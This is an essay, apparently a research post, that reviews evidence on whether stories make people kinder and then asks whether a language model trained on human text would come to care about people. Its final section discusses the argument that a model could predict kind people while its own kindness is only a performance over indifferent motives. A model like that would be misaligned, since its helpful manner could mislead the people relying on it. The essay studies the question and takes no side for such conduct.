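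The surveys can't show whether the books made anyone more tolerant, since tolerant readers may like Harry more. The link between reading and tolerance also depended on how readers felt about different characters in different studies. Vezzali and colleagues suggest that undergraduates find Harry, a schoolboy, a less relevant model, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. In the third study, students who had seen more of the Harry Potter films had less favourable attitudes towards refugees (-.26). This was clearest among the students who least wanted to be like Voldemort, the same students who seemed to benefit from the books. If the book result is evidence that Harry Potter reduces prejudice, the film result should count as evidence against that claim.

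Wimmer and colleagues also cite experiments from 2013 and 2014 in which Johnson and colleagues found that fiction reduced racial bias and prejudice against Arab Muslims. In related work, Johnson attributed such effects to readers' absorption in the story. But the absorbed readers may have been more tolerant to begin with, just as those in Johnson's study of the dropped pens may have already differed from other readers.

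### A radio drama in Rwanda

A much larger experiment took place in Rwanda, where radio had helped prepare the 1994 genocide. More than a tenth of the population died, including three quarters of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*), to promote reconciliation. It is about two communities whose conflict parallels the one between Hutus and Tutsis. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

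Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, matched 12 communities in pairs. One community in each pair, chosen at random, heard *New Dawn*, and the other heard a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. In each community, 40 adults gathered once a month for a year to hear four 20-minute episodes. Both groups listened to a drama with other people, so any difference between them should be due to what the drama was about.

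*New Dawn* barely changed what people believed. Its listeners were no more likely than the others to think that marriage between groups brings peace or that bystanders share responsibility for violence. Two beliefs moved in the wrong direction. *New Dawn* listeners were less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, and in group discussions they more often blamed violence on "evil people" (17.4 percent compared with 4.9 percent), even though the programme taught that ordinary people can become violent.

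Their view of social norms, meaning how people do or should behave, changed more. Paluck estimated that a person with a 50 percent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40 percent chance after a year of *New Dawn*. Its listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree. The health drama similarly made its listeners slightly more likely to agree that all pregnant women should have an AIDS test.

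*New Dawn* listeners also reported more empathy for prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders (3.52 versus 3.41 on a four-point scale). However, the questions were about whether respondents imagined these people's thoughts and feelings, which is closer to perspective taking than to concern.

To observe behaviour, Paluck gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes at a farewell party and recorded how people decided to share them. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing everything to the local authority, and the others agreed. In the *New Dawn* groups, people more often objected or said that the group could manage the stereo together. The *New Dawn* group made more of these two kinds of comment combined in all six pairs. If the programme had no effect and ties were impossible, that would happen by chance one time in 64. But there were only 14 such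 comments in all the *New Dawn* groups and two in the health groups. The comments also show that people were more willing to argue and cooperate, but they don't show that people cared more about the other side.

Paluck's results suggest that a story can change how people act by changing what they think others accept, even if their private convictions stay the same. A story that makes cruelty seem acceptable could change behaviour in the same way. Paluck notes that, according to scholars of the genocide, many of the killers acted less out of personal prejudice than because authorities, neighbours and the media made killing seem appropriate.

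### *The Birth of a Nation*

D. W. Griffith's 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* is the best-known candidate for a harmful story. Its heroes are the Ku Klux Klan, the white supremacist organisation founded after the American Civil War, and it portrays Black men as lustful and violent. In one scene a white girl leaps to her death to escape a Black man, and Klansmen then lynch him. The original Klan had dissolved decades earlier. A new one began six months after the premiere, and its founder advertised for recruits next to the film's showtimes.

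The film *The Birth of a Nation* needed an orchestra and special equipment, so it toured the country for almost five years. Ang (2023) used newspaper advertisements and a trade magazine to find out when it first reached each of 621 counties. He compared the rate of lynchings and race riots before and after its arrival with the rate in other counties in the same weeks. Lynchings and race riots both rose roughly fourfold in the month after the film arrived.

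These increases are based on very few events. Only 15 of the counties had a lynching or race riot in the year after the film arrived. Ang's estimate implies about three or four extra lynchings across all 621 counties in the first month. By the usual test, neither increase was statistically significant (p = .06 for lynchings and .30 for riots). Ang also assigned the counties false arrival dates 500 times. Only two of the 500 sets of false dates produced a larger rise in lynchings than the real dates, while 37 produced a larger rise in riots.

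Ang also repeated the analysis with *Mickey*, a hit comedy from 1918, and found little sign of increased violence. This makes it less likely that any film that drew a crowd would have had the same result. Violence on screen may not be enough to cause real violence either. Ang cites a study of modern films that found assaults fell on the day violent films came out, apparently because would-be attackers were watching them.

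Ang's other main result concerns the new Klan. By 1930, 56 percent of the counties that had shown the film had been home to a Klan chapter, compared with 25 percent of the others. But the counties that showed the film were also larger and more urban, so Ang compared counties that had a theatre in 1914, before the film existed, with counties that did not. He divided the difference in Klan chapters by the difference in screenings. The same kind of ratio can estimate the effect of absorption from reading instructions.

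After adjusting for population and other characteristics, Ang estimated that showing the film made a Klan chapter 66 percentage points more likely. This assumes that theatres affected the Klan only by showing this film. In support, Ang notes that theatres did not significantly predict Klan chapters in Kansas, where the governor banned the film, and neither did theatres that opened after 1918 in other states. But a single state has too few counties for a precise comparison, and towns that built theatres early may have differed from later ones in ways that also attracted the Klan. The estimate is also about twice the raw difference of 31 points. Ang attributes the gap to unrecorded screenings and to distributors favouring wealthy areas, where the Klan was weaker. In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023), Robert Kaestner disputes the evidence that the film caused the violence, the Klan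 chapters or the hate crimes a century later that Ang links to it.

The new Klan took its burning crosses and white robes from the film. The original Klan did not burn crosses, and its members wore all kinds of costumes. But this doesn't show how many viewers became more hostile. Counties that had violence after a screening also tended to have had more violence in the past, so Ang suggests that the film may have helped existing racists coordinate. As in Rwanda, the story may have changed what people thought they could do openly more than what they felt.

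### False beliefs from fiction

A story can also mislead people without making them hate anyone. Psychologists have tested this by planting false statements in fiction and asking readers what they believe about the real world. Wimmer and colleagues cite four such papers, published between 1997 and 2014, as showing that people easily pick up false information from fiction, even though they know authors make things up. One proposed explanation is that readers remember a claim but forget its source.

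Paluck cites an experiment in which fiction influenced people less when the story overlapped with their own lives, because they read it more critically. That may explain why *New Dawn* did so little to change Rwandans' beliefs. Many of them objected to its message that violence does not come suddenly. They agreed that tension had built up before the genocide, but they remembered the killing as a surprise.

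This could encourage prejudice, because people rely most on stories for their picture of groups they have never met. A reader who knows no refugees, for example, has little to check a novel's refugee against. But the experiments mostly concern factual claims, and a false belief about a group need not make anyone care less about its members. It is also unclear, according to Wimmer and colleagues, whether people learn more falsehoods than truths from fiction overall.

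### Is harm the likelier effect?

In *Learning Implicit Biases from Fiction* (2022), the philosophers Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend argue that experiments in which a story reduces prejudice do not show that fiction in general does so, because the same process that lets one story reduce a bias will let another increase it. They focus on implicit biases, which affect how a person treats members of a group without that person noticing.

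One such process is evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because it keeps appearing alongside something pleasant or unpleasant. The philosopher Noël Carroll suggested that the film *Philadelphia* could make audiences warmer towards gay people by showing a gay man with a loving family. Goffin and Friend reply that *The Birth of a Nation* uses the same technique when it cuts between heroic Klansmen and Black men attacking people. A single book can have both effects. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* helped turn Northern readers against slavery, but it also left readers with a lasting stereotype by making its Black hero admirable for his humility towards white people.

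So far, the argument shows only that stories can push either way. Goffin and Friend think harm is more likely because most authors share the biases of their society, including biases they consciously reject. They cite a 2009 study by Weisbuch and colleagues of 11 television shows, including *CSI* and *Grey's Anatomy*, which feature Black scientists and doctors. White actors often leaned away slightly from Black actors or squinted at them. People who watched scenes with this body language then showed more racial bias on a test of how quickly they paired faces with good and bad words. Viewers who don't notice the body language can't easily resist its message, as they could a message they found repellent.

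The television study is good evidence that biased scenes can influence viewers. It is weaker evidence about whole programmes, because the researchers chose scenes that contained the bias, while an entire episode would also include scenes like the Black surgeon saving a patient.

Another gap in the argument is that a biased story probably makes a reader more biased only if it is more biased than the reader's other sources of information. If novels reflect the average prejudice of their society, they might move unusually tolerant and unusually prejudiced readers slightly toward that average and leave most people unchanged. Goffin and Friend partly concede this. They accept that fiction probably reflects existing biases more than it creates them, and they conclude that it does very little harm because people absorb the same biases from family, school and everyone they meet. The same reasoning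 also limits the good that fiction could do.

Their criticism of the favourable experiments is more convincing than their prediction of harm. Vezzali's team chose passages that condemn prejudice, and LaBenevolencija wrote its drama to promote peace. Testing stories selected or written to do good can't show whether other stories do harm. The experiments also seldom measured judgments about outgroups, where an increase in prejudice would be most likely to appear. In the 2024 meta-analysis, which Friend co-wrote, only 14 percent of the experimental effect sizes concerned such judgments. The average effect across those experiments is weak evidence about the kinds of stories they didn't test.

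### Feeling for one side

Even a story that increases empathy can have bad effects if readers feel that empathy for only some people. Chang calls this parochial empathy, meaning empathy for members of one's own group, and warns that it may increase bias between groups. Goffin and Friend cite research showing that people empathise more readily with members of their own group. They argue that much of the literary canon takes the perspective of the socially dominant, so readers who learn empathy from it may empathise even more with people who already receive the most empathy.

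Extra concern for one person can harm others without any hostility towards them. A manager who feels for a friend's unemployed son and gives him a job is being kind, but a better-qualified stranger misses out, even though the manager cares no less about the stranger than before. Goffin and Friend argue that favours of this kind preserve inequality.

Feeling for one person can lead to anger at another. Suppose a foreign lodger in the novel about the widow steals her savings. The more a reader feels for her, the angrier they are likely to be at him, and if he is the only foreigner in the book, some of that anger may spread to others like him. *The Birth of a Nation* depends on this reaction, because the audience has to feel for the girl who jumps to her death if it is to cheer the Klan's revenge. The film may even have increased sympathy between former enemies. *Reconciliation Narratives* (Ang,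 Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) found that its rhetoric spread through newspaper discussion of patriotism and of reconciliation between North and South. The film could therefore bring white Americans closer to one another while harming Black Americans.

The evidence for this last step is much weaker than the evidence that empathy is uneven. Researchers could test it by writing two versions of a story with the same victim and the same crime, and describing the victim's thoughts and feelings in only one. If readers of that version felt more for the victim and also became more hostile to the culprit's group, that would support the idea.

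A story doesn't have to take sides in this way. *New Dawn* has sympathetic characters in both communities, and its villains include leaders who urge violence. Its listeners reported more empathy for a list of people that included genocide survivors and prisoners, and many of the prisoners were accused of taking part in the killing. This is only one experiment, and it didn't compare *New Dawn* with a one-sided drama, but it suggests that a story can widen people's sympathies if it shows what characters on more than one side think and feel.

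### All stories or chosen ones?

If a story's effect depends on its content, the average effect of reading depends on which stories people read. If six stories in ten reduced prejudice by 0.10 standard deviations and the other four increased it by the same amount, the average effect would be a reduction of 0.02. An experiment on randomly chosen stories would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it. An average close to zero could therefore result from many real effects that mostly cancel out.

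The best available evidence on ordinary reading comes from the 2024 meta-analysis, which found a correlation of .10 between lifetime fiction reading and judgments about outgroups. People who read more fiction are, if anything, slightly more favourable to outgroups. That counts against the idea that ordinary reading does much harm, but education could explain a correlation this small. And because people choose their own books, tolerant readers may never pick up the novels that would make them less tolerant.

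Stories chosen for a purpose are more likely to have a predictable effect. *New Dawn* and the health drama each shifted norms on their own subject, and *The Birth of a Nation* was followed by violence while *Mickey* was not. But choosing well is hard, whether for a school reading list or for the text used to train a language model. *Grey's Anatomy* cast Black actors as doctors but still broadcast body language that could make viewers more biased. *New Dawn* was meant to teach that ordinary people can become violent, but its listeners talked more about evil people. We can't predict a story's effect from good intentions and an admirable message alone, so anyone choosing stories to make people kinder has to test their effects.

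## Does understanding people lead to caring about them?

Experiments on fiction best support the claim that stories improve readers' understanding of other people, though even that support is modest. Concluding from this that reading makes people kinder assumes that people who understand others better also care about them more. Psychologists have tested that assumption with prisoners, schoolchildren and university students, in studies that didn't involve stories.

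### People who understand but don't care

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, impulsiveness and a readiness to manipulate others. People have these traits to different degrees, so researchers study them in the general population as well as in prisons. If understanding reliably produced concern, people with strong psychopathic traits should be bad at working out what others think.

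Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, compared four groups of boys aged 9 to 16: 21 with psychopathic tendencies (behaviour problems combined with callous traits), 23 with behaviour problems alone, 21 with autism, and a comparison group of 31 with none of these. The boys imagined using aggression to get something they wanted and rated how much they would care about the results. Those with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than the comparison boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. Yet every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks on a test of theory of mind (understanding what other people think), which used a story about a boy who hides some chocolate without realising that a girl is watching. The autistic boys did worse on this test but said they would care about victims as much as the comparison boys did.

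This split may be less clear than it looks, because the test with the chocolate was so easy that almost all the boys got nearly everything right. In a harder test, the boys described animated triangles that seemed to trick each other. Those with psychopathic tendencies averaged 12.3 points, the comparison boys 13.8, and the autistic boys 11.2. The gap between the first two groups was about 0.6 standard deviations. It was not statistically significant, but a study with groups this small can easily miss a difference of that size.

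*Dissecting empathy* (Lockwood, Bird and colleagues, 2013) found a similar split in 110 adults from the general population. People with stronger psychopathic traits shared less of the emotion they saw in photographs of faces (r = -.26), but they described the triangles about as well as anyone else (r = -.05). The difference between these two correlations is only just significant by a standard test (p is about .04). People who did well on one task tended to do well on the other (r = .40), so understanding and shared feeling usually go together to some extent.

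The best estimate of how psychopathic traits relate to theory of mind comes from *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 7,463 people. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tasks (r = -.13), whether the tasks concerned thoughts or feelings. On average, then, they are not brilliant readers of minds, contrary to the popular image of the psychopath. Song and colleagues suggest that some psychopathic manipulation may be shallow flattery that involves little insight. But this correlation accounts for under 2 percent of the variation. Theory of mind is largely intact in people with these traits, so its small weakness is a poor explanation for their callousness.

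The claim that people with psychopathy lack empathy is less settled than textbooks imply. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, a review of 66 studies that used the standard clinical checklist for psychopathy, describes it as an assumption that has had little scrutiny. The reviewers could not pool the results because the studies reported them too differently.

Psychopathic people may also differ in when they use their understanding of others. Drayton and colleagues showed male prisoners a cartoon figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. Most people count the dots they can see more slowly when the figure can see a different number, because they take in its view without meaning to. The more psychopathic men were slowed less, but they were accurate when the task required them to judge what the figure could see. One of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2018) that psychopaths seem able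 to consider other people's thoughts, but only when it serves a goal.

### Bullies and schemers

In 1999, Sutton, Smith and Swettenham challenged the stereotype of the bully as a socially clumsy child. They used stories to test how well 193 children aged 7 to 10 understood thoughts and emotions. The ringleaders of bullying scored higher than their followers, the victims, and the children who defended the victims. The defenders presumably cared the most, but they did not have the best understanding.

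Not all children who bully are ringleaders. Shakoor and colleagues (2012) followed 2,232 British children from age 5 and found that those who had become bullies by 12 had, on average, scored slightly lower than their peers on theory of mind tests at 5. Perhaps ringleaders differ from other bullies because organising a gang takes more insight into people than hitting someone does.

Machiavellianism is a cynical and calculating attitude to other people. Paal and Bereczkei (2007) found no correlation between Machiavellianism and theory of mind in adults, although Machiavellian people were much less cooperative. As with psychopathy, the evidence suggests that they understand others about as well as most people do but use that understanding differently.

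### Teaching children to lie

All these studies compare people who already differ in many ways. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) instead tried to improve children's understanding of other people's minds and see how the children used it.

Each child, aged about 3, hid a sweet under one of two cups while a researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where it was and looked wherever the child pointed. If the researcher found the sweet, the child lost it. The study included only the 42 children who told the truth all ten times. Some of them, chosen at random, received six sessions of training in theory of mind, and the others practised reasoning about quantities. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes one theory of mind exercise in which a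 child opened a pencil box, found something else inside, and had to work out what another person would expect it to contain.

When the children played the hiding game again, the trained children lied in about 6 out of 10 rounds and the others lied in fewer than 2, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The trained children were still lying more a month later.

The children wanted the sweets from the beginning, and one wins this game by misleading the other player. The training seems to have given them a way to get what they already wanted, so the result doesn't mean that understanding corrupts children. It's less clear which part of the training mattered. In a longitudinal study of theory of mind, executive function and lying, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times over about eight months. Children who understood that people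 want different things, or that people know only what they have had a chance to learn, went on to lie more. Understanding false beliefs, which the pencil box is used to teach, did not predict later lying.

Similar training can also lead children to tell lies that spare someone's feelings. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 66 children aged 9 and 10. A researcher gave each child a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper, said she had chosen it personally, and asked how the child liked it. The team kept only the children who answered truthfully. One group then spent four weekly lessons discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, while the other discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks later, the first group scored 0.81 on a two-point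 scale of polite lying, compared with 0.21 for the second. After six months, the difference had disappeared.

This experiment is closer to reading fiction than Ding's was, but besides improving understanding, the lessons gave children practice in influencing people, because the teacher asked what a character could do or say to change another character's mind. Each group also had a single teacher, so the teachers may have caused some of the difference between groups. A child who praises a garbage bag may be protecting the researcher's feelings or only avoiding an awkward moment.

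Together, the two experiments suggest that children can use the same ability to benefit themselves or someone else. Gao and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which theory of mind was about equally related to selfish lies and kind ones. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found that children aged 3 to 5 who understood false beliefs better were more likely to lie to get someone else a reward.

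### Are perceptive children kinder?

Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found that children with better theory of mind behaved slightly more prosocially on average (r = .19). The correlation appeared for helping, cooperating and comforting. It was similar for boys and girls, and for tests about other people's thoughts and tests about their emotions, but was slightly stronger from the age of 6.

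If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .19 means that about 56 percent of children with above-average theory of mind would be above average in prosocial behaviour, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Imuta and colleagues call the association relatively weak. The correlation also doesn't show that understanding people makes children kind. Kind children may have more friends and so get more practice at understanding people, or parents who talk about feelings may encourage both.

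In a 2016 study of 265 adults, Decety and Yoder found that those who reported more perspective taking and more empathic concern were also more sensitive to injustice against others. People's tendency to share emotions did not predict this sensitivity. Chang concludes from such evidence that the components of empathy "can dissociate entirely", which is too strong, since a non-significant correlation may still be above zero. Decety and Yoder also used questionnaires, and people who like to think of themselves as fair may like to think of themselves as considerate too.

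### Is the concern real?

Even someone who feels for a sufferer and then helps may be acting only to relieve their own distress. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades trying to distinguish that motive from concern for the sufferer.

Batson's main method was to vary how easily people could leave instead of helping someone who was suffering. Leaving can end a person's own distress just as well as helping, and is usually easier, but it doesn't make the sufferer better off. People who feel mainly distress should therefore help much less when leaving is easy, whereas people who feel concern for the sufferer should help about as often either way.

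In 1981, Batson and colleagues showed 44 women what appeared to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was visibly suffering, and the experimenter asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place. Some participants could leave after watching two rounds of shocks, while the others would have to watch them all. The researchers also varied participants' concern for Elaine by giving them a questionnaire that made her seem either similar to them or very different. In a second experiment, they used a placebo pill with supposed emotional side effects to influence whether participants interpreted their reaction to Elaine as distress or concern.

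Toi and Batson (1982) used perspective-taking instructions instead. Their 84 participants heard a recording about Carol, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and needed someone to go through her lecture notes with her. The researchers told half of them to imagine how Carol felt and the other half to listen objectively. Participants could easily avoid seeing Carol if she was going to study at home, but not if she was about to join their class.

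| Experiment | Group | Offered help when escape was easy | Offered help when escape was hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaine, first | Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine, first | Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine, second | Mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Elaine, second | Mainly concern | 83% | 58% |
| Carol | Listened objectively | 33% | 76% |
| Carol | Imagined her feelings | 71% | 81% |

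In all three experiments, an easy escape sharply reduced helping among people expected to feel less concern, but not among those expected to feel more. Most of these percentages describe only 11 or 12 people (the 18 percent is two women), so the consistent pattern is more convincing than any single figure.

### What critics and replications found

People who feel strongly for Elaine will still remember her after they leave the room, so they may expect to go on feeling bad unless they help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that such people help to relieve their own sadness. When they led participants to believe that a drug was temporarily keeping their mood from changing, so that helping could not cheer them up, those with high empathy helped less. Batson's team replied in 1989 with experiments in which participants who felt concern still helped, even when they expected something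 else to improve their mood soon.

In 1997, Cialdini's group proposed a different explanation. People who imagine another's feelings may come to see that person as partly themselves, so they help partly for their own sake. When the group controlled for this sense of overlap, concern no longer predicted helping. Batson disputed this too, with experiments in which concern led to helping without any sign of overlap.

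McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) ran a large preregistered version of this kind of experiment online. Concern for a distressed stranger predicted the quality of the support that participants gave, while self-focused emotions and overlap did not explain it, which favours Batson. But instructions to imagine the stranger's feelings did not clearly increase concern compared with no instructions, while instructions to stay objective lowered it. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (2020), a meta-analysis by McAuliffe and others, reported the same results.

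So the gap in Toi and Batson's experiment may have appeared because telling people to listen objectively suppressed their concern, not because imagining Carol's feelings created it. People may feel concern for a suffering stranger by default, perhaps because they already imagine the stranger's feelings without being told to. This weakens the idea that a story could create concern just by leading readers to take someone's perspective. It also suggests another explanation for why people who read for entertainment helped less in Johnson's experiment on mental imagery. The instruction to enjoy the story may have made them less helpful than they would have been without it.

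Perspective taking seems to do even less for callous people. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners and concluded that imagining another person in pain does not evoke empathy in those with psychopathy. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* reports that, among 100 female students, the more callous ones had weaker brain responses to pictures of injuries when they imagined the injuries happening to someone else, but not when they imagined being injured themselves. Brain responses are an indirect measure of concern, but these results fit the view that perspective taking depends on a capacity to care that some people largely lack.

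### Bloom's case against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that people would behave better if they relied less on empathy, meaning feeling what others feel. Bloom regards understanding other minds as morally neutral, since a torturer needs it as much as a therapist does. In Bloom's view, shared feeling is like a spotlight that falls on one person at a time, usually someone attractive, nearby or similar to ourselves, and it is no stronger for a million victims than for a hundred. It can also exhaust people who care for the sick and make others want revenge on a victim's behalf. Bloom recommends compassion instead, meaning concern for others without sharing their pain, guided by reasoning about what will help most.

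Some of Bloom's best evidence comes from Batson's own laboratory. In a 1995 experiment, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list. They could move her to the front, ahead of children who needed help more urgently. About a third of those who had listened objectively did so, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. Bloom also cites a 2014 meta-analysis in which empathy accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in aggression, so a lack of empathy is a poor explanation for cruelty.

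The best reply to Bloom is that Batson's experiments measured concern, the motive Bloom wants to keep. Participants rated how sympathetic, tender, warm and compassionate they felt. If imagining Sheri's illness led them to treat other children unfairly, Bloom's objection to shared feeling also applies to compassion, and giving up shared feeling would not remove the bias. Bloom can answer that reasoning can correct the bias. But people can also apply reasoning to shared feeling, and the psychologist Jamil Zaki has argued that people have considerable control over when they empathise and with whom.

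I think the reply refutes Bloom's claim that compassion is the fairer motive, but most of the warning still applies, because someone who cares intensely about one child also needs to think about the others on the list.

### What understanding adds

Understanding is linked to kindness in the meta-analysis on children but not in the psychopathy studies. Both results would follow if understanding mainly helps people do what they already want to do.

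Suppose that 80 of 100 children generally wish their classmates well, and that better understanding makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to help because they notice who needs it. The other 20 want to exploit their classmates, and better understanding makes them 10 points less likely to help. Helping would rise by 6 points on average (0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 10). Researchers would find a weak positive correlation like Imuta's, even though understanding had made no child more caring. They could test this explanation by measuring concern and theory of mind in the same children. Theory of mind should predict helping strongly among children who care about others, and weakly or negatively among those who don't.

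People who care about others still need to understand them, because they can't respond to a need they haven't noticed. The autistic boys in the study by Jones and colleagues cared about victims as much as other boys did when the scenario stated what the victim felt. In daily life, nobody usually states it, and a boy who misses the signs may seem cold even though he would have been kind had he known. Better understanding could lead directly to him helping more. It could also give people new concerns, for example by showing them that a group they had never thought about was suffering, although the weak effect of perspective-taking instructions is a reason not to expect this often.

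Stories could help caring readers in the same way. A woman might learn from the novel about the widow that a cheerful voice on the phone can hide loneliness. If she already cares about her widowed neighbour, she may start visiting him. A fraudster could learn the same thing and use it to choose whom to call. Understanding people helps readers do what they already want to do, and it benefits others when readers already care about them.

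## Why might a system that predicts human text care about people, or not?

If understanding people mainly helps us do what we already want to do, its effect on a language model depends on what motives the model has, if any. Before pretraining, a model's internal numbers are random, so it has no motives that better understanding could serve. Any concern for people would have to come from the pretraining text or from later training. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, and experiments on human readers settle only part of the dispute.

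### How far does the evidence from readers carry over?

A reader of the novel about the widow has already been lonely, felt sorry for people and wanted to be liked, so the story can engage these emotions without having to create them. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how the world looks to a person who lacks them. Such a person sees Ahmed in a queue and learns that he wants ice cream and that queueing is how to get it. This gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream, and no reason to mind if Ahmed looks sad. Learning more about Ahmed's thoughts wouldn't change that, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. If a model learned only facts from its text, we would expect it to know a lot about people and be indifferent to them, like this observer.

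But a model that learns in pretraining to expect a kind remark at some point in a text thereby becomes more likely to write one there, even with no wish to imitate anyone. Reading doesn't do this to people. As Byrnes points out, a person who hears a kind remark learns to expect such remarks, but making one also takes a wish to do so and separate commands to the mouth. People also copy selectively. They are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

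In the pooled experiments, a short text moved readers by about 0.14 standard deviations, but those readers had also been shaped by years of family, school and friends. A model learns almost entirely from text, so the small effect on people doesn't limit how large the effect on a model could be. A person who had grown up with only books for company would be a closer comparison, but psychologists have no such people to study. A large effect could also be harmful, because stories can spread contempt as well as sympathy.

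### What does prediction reward?

Suppose that many stories include a scene in which a neighbour finds the widow crying on her doorstep. In scenes that are otherwise alike, the neighbour helps her 80 percent of the time and is cruel to her 20 percent of the time. Developers score a model's predictions with a quantity called the loss, which pretraining tries to make as small as possible:

loss = -log₂(probability the model gave to what came next)

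This logarithm gives the loss in bits. A model that assigns an 80 percent probability to help has a loss of 0.32 bits when the neighbour helps and 2.32 bits when the neighbour is cruel. Its average loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. A model that assigns a 99 percent probability to help does slightly better on the kind scenes, but its loss is 6.64 bits on each cruel one, so its average loss is 1.34 bits.

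| Probability the model gives to help | Average loss if 80% of scenes show help | Average loss if 99% of scenes show help |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.92 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 1.34 | 0.08 |

Training a model only to predict text therefore penalises it for predicting more kindness than the text contains. The very kind forecast does worse than a coin toss on the first set of stories but does best on the second, so developers who want kinder predictions can change the training text.

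The penalty applies only to scenes that the model can't tell apart. If earlier pages show that this neighbour is generous, a good predictor will raise its estimate of the chance that the neighbour helps. It will lower that estimate if they show the neighbour stealing from her. Pretraining rewards a model for working out what kind of person someone is and predicting accordingly.

The loss also depends only on the probabilities. A system that somehow felt for the widow and one that was completely indifferent would both score 0.72 if they gave cruelty its 20 percent probability. Pretraining penalises concern only when it distorts the predictions, and never rewards it directly. Whether anything like concern develops depends on how a model arrives at its predictions, and the main arguments differ on this.

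### The actress who doesn't get drunk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI would wipe out humanity. They think a model's ability to predict people gives us no reason to expect it to care about them. In the book's online supplement, *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She may become able to play any of them, but she doesn't get drunk. Drunkenness would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse one drunk with another. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober. By the same reasoning, a model could predict kind people very well without becoming kind.

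They accept that humans often predict another person's anger by becoming a little angry themselves. This works because people have similar brains, so they can use their own as a template for someone else's. A model starts out nothing like a human and has to work people out from scratch, so they expect it to find other methods. They apply this even to a model trained only on humanity's kindest words. It might move them to tears, they write, but its kindness "wouldn't be real". They claim only that this kind of training shouldn't be expected to produce anything like a human mental state by default, not that no machine could have one.

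Zack Davis answers them in *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist asks why the argument wouldn't also show that a model can predict sums without doing arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers who looked inside small networks trained to predict such sums found that the networks arrange the numbers in a circle and calculate with their positions. The pessimist replies that there is nothing more to arithmetic than this knowledge, whereas someone can know all about drunks without being drunk.

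Kindness doesn't fit either comparison well. It requires more than giving the right answers, because concern is a motive. But drunkenness impairs almost any mental work, while wishing people well doesn't, as long as the wish doesn't influence the forecast. When the optimist asks why being nice would interfere with prediction, the pessimist replies instead that a model of a nice person would be only one part of the system, and nothing would put that part in charge, just as an employee's beliefs about what the boss wants don't take control of the employee's mind.

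The optimist answers that a language model is a model of people, not an agent that has one. The actress argument seems weakest to me here, because the actress had a mind and aims of her own before she entered the bar, and an untrained network has neither. This difference doesn't make the model's kindness real, but it removes one reason to assume that somebody else is behind the performance.

 

Research on a real model's internal activity also complicates the comparison. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a pattern for each emotion. The "loving" pattern was active just before the model replied in all 12 test conversations, which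 ranged from a baby's first steps to a break-in.

The patterns also affected what the model chose. The researchers repeatedly asked it which of two activities it would prefer, and used its answers to rank 64 activities with Elo scores, the rating system used for chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time after the increase and about 15 percent after the decrease.

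According to Anthropic's summary of this work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the model inherited these patterns from pretraining and uses them both for characters in stories and for Claude. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. This counts against the idea that a model's emotional behaviour is superficial and unrelated to the processes underneath.

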